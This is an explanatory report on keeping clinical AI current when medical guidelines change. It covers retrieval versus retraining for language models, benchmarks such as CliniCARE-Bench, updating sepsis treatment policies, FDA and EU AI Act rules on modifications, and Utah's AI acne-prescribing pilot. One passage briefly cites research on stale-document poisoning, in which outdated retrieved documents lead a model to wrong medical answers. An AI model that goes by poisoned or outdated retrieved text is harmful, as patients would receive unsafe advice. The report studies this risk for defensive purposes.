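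An old test can penalise a model for following current guidelines. In the study, accuracy on lung cancer questions in an older benchmark fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after extended-matching training, because many of the benchmark's answers follow outdated guidance. Accuracy on lung cancer cases in the new test rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

Bergamaschi and colleagues provide a better comparison of retrieval and direct supply, using one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 3,200 general cases.

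| Material given to the model | Plans that followed the guidance |
|---|---|
| None | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 83.4% |
| Up to five documents the model chose from a library | 88.9% |
| The correct document | 92.4% |
| The relevant section of that document | 96.2% |

The researchers wrote the cases and marking criteria from these same documents, so the model had something close to the answer key in the last two rows. The difference between those rows is still informative, because a full document covers many kinds of patient and the extra text can lead a model to apply the wrong part.

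Retrieval works better when the diagnosis is already clear. The model's choices included the correct document in 97.3% of treatment cases, but in only 56.1% of cases that first required a diagnosis.

Retrieval can also find the wrong version of a guideline. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Ordinary retrieval ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, and the two versions match almost equally well. The paper cites a system that tracks versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval, though not on a medical test. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can make a model answer medical questions wrongly that it gets right unaided, and that reliable dates on documents reduce the problem.

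When a hospital adopts a new edition of a guideline, the evidence best supports giving the model the relevant section, provided that someone removes the old version. Retrieval, preferably from a dated library of local guidelines, is more practical when nobody can predict the question. Further training helps when no document is available, but developers must repeat it as guidance changes.

### Applying a rule to a patient's record

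Even with the right rule, a model has to find the facts that the rule depends on. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CliniCARE-Bench* with 25 types of question, each applied to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV. One asks whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The rule requires creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times its baseline. To apply it, the model has to establish the baseline, check every later reading, distinguish the time of the scan from the time a doctor ordered it, and find out whether the patient was already on dialysis.

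The 16 systems could answer each of the 750 cases with yes, no, "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous". Their accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. It was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower when Chatrath and colleagues counted only correct answers reached without a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code.

The systems could consult a library of guidelines and other standards. Most of the documents they cited were relevant, but the systems typically cited only about half of the documents that governed the case. Removing the library from five systems changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

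This seems to conflict with the 15-point gain Bergamaschi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they chose cases where guidance had just changed, whereas the kidney question already includes much of its rule. The comparison without the library also used only 148 cases, which may be too few to detect a modest effect.

One patient with liver disease shows the difference between recalling a rule and applying it. The patient had confusion and fluid in the abdomen, but the records contained no test of that fluid, so nobody could tell whether it was infected. The correct answer was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, and seven of them ruled out infection. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to flag the missing test, and it still answered no.

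Most of the reference answers are the majority verdict of three AI systems. That verdict matched a clinician's in 64 of 70 checked cases. GPT-5.5 was one of the three and led the test by only half a point, so its lead means little. The AI judges that graded the systems' methods disagreed about a heart-failure treatment whose correctness depended on when the patient was treated. Because MIMIC-IV does not include exact dates, even a system that could recall every edition of the guideline might not be able to tell which one applied.

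## What should happen to a policy in use when guidelines or treatments change?

Suppose a hospital's sepsis policy still aims for a MAP of 65 mm Hg in every adult after the 2026 guideline lowers the target to 60–65 for older patients. The hospital has to notice the change, find the part of the policy it affects, choose a response, test it and record the new version. A changed target may need only a small edit. A new drug is harder to add, because the policy may have no action for it and no records of its effects. Regulators also limit the changes a manufacturer can make without a new review.

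### Noticing the change and finding what it affects

Software that monitors patient data can't detect a new guideline on the day it comes out, because patients and their treatment are the same as the day before. Someone at the hospital or the manufacturer has to watch for new guideline editions, drug labels, safety warnings and major trials.

Changes in practice eventually appear in the data. Zhao recommends monitoring the actions a policy recommends, outcomes overall and in subgroups, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. A change that affects few patients may barely show in overall figures. Suppose doctors override 30% of a policy's 5,000 monthly recommendations, and 200 of them are to give more norepinephrine to an older patient with a MAP of 60 to 64. If doctors start overriding 80% of those 200 instead of 30%, the overall rate rises only to 32%.

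Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes a different check, in which a language model gives each piece of AI advice two scores, one for agreement with the institution's rules and one for how well the evidence supports the stated reasons. Advice that follows an outdated protocol could score high on the first and low on the second. In a small demonstration, the two scores differed for 51% of outputs. The method is still mostly a proposal, and it would miss a guideline change if the scoring model received only old documents.

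Once staff know about a change, they have to find every part of the specification it affects. The number 65 may appear in the reward, in a filter and in the test cases that define a correct answer, and the new range also requires the policy to know the patient's age. A table linking each guideline recommendation to the parts that depend on it would speed up this search. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests a similar table that links each planned change to the methods for making and testing it. Some guideline changes won't affect the specification. For example, the stronger 2026 recommendation on antibiotic infusions doesn't affect a policy that advises only on fluid and vasopressors.

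### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | Evidence needed first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule or filter | The guideline gives a clear limit that the policy can already express | Tests that the rule reaches the right patients and leaves them an acceptable action | The policy still plans for the old standard |
| Change the reward and retrain | The change affects how treatment should unfold over time | Records of patients treated in the new way, and a fresh evaluation | It is slow and can alter unrelated advice |
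| Restrict use | Staff can identify the affected patients | Evidence that the policy still suits everyone else | Affected patients lose any benefit from the policy |
| Withdraw the policy | The advice may harm many patients, or nobody can tell which | A credible sign of harm, even without proof | All patients lose any benefit |

A hospital can combine these responses. For the new MAP range, it could start with a filter that hides advice to raise norepinephrine when a patient aged 65 or over has a MAP of at least 60. Doctors could still raise the dose if they had a reason to. But a filter that only hides increases won't prompt anyone to reduce an infusion that is holding a 70-year-old at a MAP of 68. Retraining the policy might lead it to recommend that reduction, if the records include enough patients treated to the lower range.

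Retraining can also change advice that the guideline change didn't affect. Lu and colleagues retrained a sepsis policy, changing only the random starting point, and got quite different vasopressor advice. A hospital that retrained its policy to update the advice for older patients might therefore also change the advice for 50-year-olds.

When a change affects a clearly defined group of patients, restricting the policy's use is usually better than withdrawing it. If the change concerns 100 of 1,000 patients, the hospital can switch off the advice for those 100 and keep it for the rest. Withdrawal makes more sense when the problem affects the whole policy, for instance if a trial showed that the score in its reward was a poor guide to survival.

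Returning to an earlier version of a policy can fix a faulty update, and FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for doing so. It doesn't help when the policy is out of date, because the earlier version also follows an old guideline.

### Testing and recording the new version

The tests should cover patients whose treatment should change, patients whose treatment should stay the same, and patients near the boundary. For the MAP range, boundary cases include a 64-year-old and a 65-year-old who both have a MAP of 62, and a 70-year-old with a MAP of 59.

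FDA wants manufacturers to set the pass mark in advance and compare each new version with both the original and the most recent previous version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can accumulate. If each update may score up to one point below the last, five updates could lose five points in total while each passes its comparison with the version before it. When an update fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, FDA expects the manufacturer to record the result and not implement the update.

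A policy that passes these tests can then run silently on current patients, with its recommendations hidden from clinicians. Zhao places this step after tests on old records and at other sites, and before limited use by clinicians. If 300 silent recommendations for affected patients contain no breach of the new rule, the true breach rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/300). That result shows that the edit works, but not that patients will do better.

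The version record should state which guideline edition the policy follows and when the hospital adopted it. It should also list the reward and its constants, the permitted actions, the dates of the training records, the test results and who approved the change. Doctors need some of this at the bedside. If a policy recommends more norepinephrine for a 70-year-old with a MAP of 62, a doctor who can't see the version cannot tell whether the policy is following the 2021 target or responding to something about the patient.

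### Drugs missing from the action list

Many sepsis policies convert every vasopressor into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. Suppose the conversion counts a standard vasopressin infusion as 0.1 µg/kg/min. Norepinephrine at 0.3 µg/kg/min and norepinephrine at 0.2 plus vasopressin then count as the same action, so the policy can't recommend one over the other.

The merged action's estimated value also changes with how often doctors use each treatment. Suppose 60% of patients in a given state survive on norepinephrine alone and 64% on the combination. If doctors use the combination for 10% of these patients, the merged action appears to give 60.4% survival. If they later use it for half, the figure rises to 62%, although neither treatment has improved.

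For vasopressin, developers can return to records that list each drug separately and retrain the algorithm with a separate action for each drug. OVISS, which decides only when to start vasopressin, shows that this is feasible. Developers can't do the same for angiotensin II with records that end in 2012, before the drug was in routine use. If they added an output for it, the algorithm would produce a value that no patient's outcome supported.

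A missing drug can distort the policy's other advice as well. Suppose angiotensin II has raised a patient's MAP to 70. A policy that can't register the drug may treat the patient as recovering and recommend reducing norepinephrine too soon.

Sometimes a new treatment makes every treatment a policy can choose from obsolete. Langevin recounts that in 2018 the Canadian guideline on hepatitis C advised against every treatment containing interferon, because newer antiviral drugs were available for nearly all patients. A policy trained to choose among interferon treatments would have had no acceptable treatment left to recommend.

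The safest immediate response is for the policy to give no vasopressor advice for patients who are receiving the new drug or for whom it is a serious option. Abstaining requires no evidence about the drug's effects, but the policy becomes less useful as the drug becomes more common.

Developers can also import the results of randomised trials. If survival is worth 100 points and death 0, and discounting is ignored, a simple version is

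Q(s, new) ≈ Q(s, standard) + 100 × m(s) × (1 − RR)

Here m(s) is the risk of death with standard treatment and RR is the trials' risk ratio. The 2026 panel's risk ratio for adding vasopressin was 0.89, so the formula adds 4.4 percentage points for a patient with a 40% risk of death and 1.1 for a patient with a 10% risk. The confidence interval was 0.79 to 1.01, so the effect for the 40% patient could range from a gain of 8.4 points to a loss of 0.4. A policy that used only the central estimate would recommend vasopressin for everyone.

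The formula also assumes that the risk ratio is the same for every patient, which is risky for kinds of patient the trials left out. For example, most people with both hepatitis C and HIV were ineligible for trials of the new hepatitis C antivirals, and Langevin cites later observational studies that found significantly lower cure rates in this group. Evidence suggests the causes are more social and behavioural than biological, so a developer who checked only whether the drugs should work biologically in these patients would have missed the problem.

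Waiting for new records avoids that assumption but can take a very long time. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients with septic shock a year and gives 10% of them the new drug. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the drug cuts mortality from 40% to 36%, the hospital would need records from about 1,260 treated patients and nine times as many untreated ones. Collecting these would take 25 years, so the hospital would have to pool records with many others. Early records may also be misleading, because doctors often keep a new and expensive drug for patients for whom everything else has failed.

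A reasonable sequence is to abstain at first, then offer the drug through a separate rule for patients like those in the trials. Developers can make the drug a learned action once pooled records contain enough comparable patients who did and didn't receive it.

### What FDA permits

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, and it must work with medical information such as patient records and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

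A sepsis treatment policy would almost certainly fail at least one condition for exemption from regulation as a device. The FDA counts repeated measurements from a monitor as a pattern, and considers users unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice. It lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, but software that interprets daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt.

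Exempt software is easier to update because the developer can switch to a new edition of a guideline without asking FDA, though FDA recommends telling users which guideline the advice comes from, with its date or version. The policies that advise on the most urgent decisions, where an outdated target could do harm fastest, therefore have to go through the most procedure before anyone can correct them.

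A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan allows FDA to authorise certain changes in advance. The plan has three parts, which describe the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. FDA reissued its guidance on these plans in August 2025 and kept the same three parts, but the details below come from the December 2024 edition.

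Whether a new clinical standard fits such a plan depends on how the manufacturer wrote the plan. FDA gives a similar hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer has an authorised plan to retrain the software for a particular group of patients, but has to use a different reference standard, which defines the right answer. FDA would require a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining.

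A new guideline edition can create the same difficulty. If a plan from 2024 defines success as agreement with the 2021 sepsis guideline, a policy updated to follow the range in the 2026 edition will do worse on that test. Testing it against the 2026 edition instead would depart from the plan.

A manufacturer could try to plan for guideline changes. It might propose that if the panel changes its MAP target for an age group, the new target will apply to that group, within limits of 55 to 75 mm Hg, and the tests will use the guideline edition in force at the time. This proposal is specific enough to test, but FDA might not accept it, because nobody can show in advance that a future panel's target will be safe. A promise to follow any future recommendation would be much too vague, since FDA wants a limited number of specific changes.

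Adding a new drug to a policy would probably require a new submission. FDA gives the example of software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer uses the same images to train it to detect a collapsed lung too, which it does equally accurately. FDA would require a new submission because the plan didn't include this function. Adding vasopressin to a policy that previously set only a merged vasopressor dose looks comparable.

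A plan also doesn't require a manufacturer to keep its policy up to date. FDA wants the data used for updates to reflect the current standard of care, but it doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a deviation from the plan.

### What the EU AI Act permits

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system also counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance with the Act.

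As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after it reaches the market are not substantial if the provider planned them and included them in the initial assessment. A sepsis policy that stays fixed until its manufacturer edits a rule doesn't obviously qualify. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds the combined effect of the Act and EU device law unclear even for devices that keep learning.

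Official guidance seems to read the exception more broadly. According to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group says that changes planned and assessed at the start are not substantial modifications, and that they should not count as changes to the certified device under device law either. On that reading, a planned change to a blood pressure target could go ahead, but the manufacturer would still have had to foresee it.

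These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them are now in force. High-risk systems in fields such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and this date would normally apply to a sepsis policy sold as a device. The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

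The AI Act's grace period for existing systems could also discourage updates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that, under Article 111(2), a significant change in design can end this period. If regulators treated a new treatment target as such a change, a manufacturer could delay its new duties by keeping the old target.

### Utah's acne pilot

In a Utah pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

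The short list limits the harm from a bad decision, and topical acne treatment is far less dangerous than a vasopressor infusion. But the stages depend only on the number of patients, so if someone added a drug to the list after the 500th patient, only the weekly sample would protect the first people to receive it, unless the count restarted for that drug.

An agreement for such a pilot should therefore state who may change the list and how much supervision a new entry needs. The state should approve additions, because a company that could add drugs on its own would be extending its own permission. But after a safety warning, the company and the supervising physicians should each be able to remove a drug immediately. Even a good record on the original list offers limited reassurance, since 500 patients without a serious reaction would rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

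### Who answers for outdated advice

In negligence cases, courts generally ask what a reasonable doctor would have done at the time, and treat a clinical guideline as evidence of that rather than as law. A doctor isn't negligent merely for departing from a conditional recommendation with good reason, and may still be at fault for following one if the patient had an obvious reason to avoid the treatment. Governments could make compliance compulsory, but Langevin expects this to be inefficient in several cases, because outcomes are uncertain and doctors and guideline panels have different information.

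Responsibility for outdated advice from a policy depends partly on who could have prevented it. Suppose that in September 2026 a policy still targets a MAP of 65 in a 70-year-old, and the extra norepinephrine causes a dangerous heart rhythm. If the manufacturer released an update in May and the hospital never installed it, the hospital probably bears the most responsibility. If the manufacturer knew about the new range and neither updated the policy nor warned its customers, more of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer. The doctor bears more responsibility if the screen clearly showed that the policy used the 2021 edition and there was time to check. National law decides how liability is divided, but a court might be unable to establish these facts without version records.

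In an emergency, a manufacturer has a weak case for relying on the doctor to catch the error. The FDA regulates urgent advice partly because users are unlikely to have time to examine its basis. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors said they would stop most unsafe recommendations, but those included extreme doses. A target that is 5 mm Hg too high is much harder to notice. In the last stage of the Utah pilot, most prescriptions reach the patient without a doctor seeing them first, so doctors cannot catch errors in them beforehand.

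A manufacturer could also break device law by releasing a medically sound correction before it is authorised. FDA warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", and that it may respond with seizure or an injunction. Until the correction is authorised, the hospital can protect patients by no longer using the affected advice.

### Updating quickly or waiting

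Delaying a new recommendation harms patients if the recommendation is right. Suppose it affects 100 patients a month and would prevent three deaths among them if correct, but cause three if mistaken. If the evidence makes it 80% likely to be correct, adopting it prevents an average of 1.8 deaths a month (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3), so waiting six months would lead to about 11 more deaths on average. At 55% confidence, the expected gain is only 0.3 deaths prevented a month, and a small risk of a programming error could outweigh it.

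Hospitals have reason to wait before updating a policy because later trials have overturned some recommendations, such as early goal-directed therapy and tight glucose control. The main evidence for each came from a single hospital, and both added intensive treatment. A hospital has more reason to wait when a new recommendation shares those features, or when results from a large trial are due soon. It has less reason to wait when several trials in different places have had similar results, or when the change removes a treatment that may be harmful.

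A guideline's publication date also doesn't reliably show how current its evidence is. Three relevant trials, for example, reported too late to affect the 2026 recommendations. Before turning a recommendation into a rule, staff should look for trials that appeared after the panel's search.

A hospital can make some parts of an update sooner than others. It can quickly add a filter that stops a policy from recommending that doctors raise an older patient's MAP above 60, because the filter leaves the decision with the doctor and is easy to undo. Retraining the policy to aim for the lower range deserves more caution. If a later edition of the guideline restored the target of 65, staff could remove the filter the same day. A retrained policy, however, would already have influenced treatment, so the new records would contain fewer older patients treated to the restored target.
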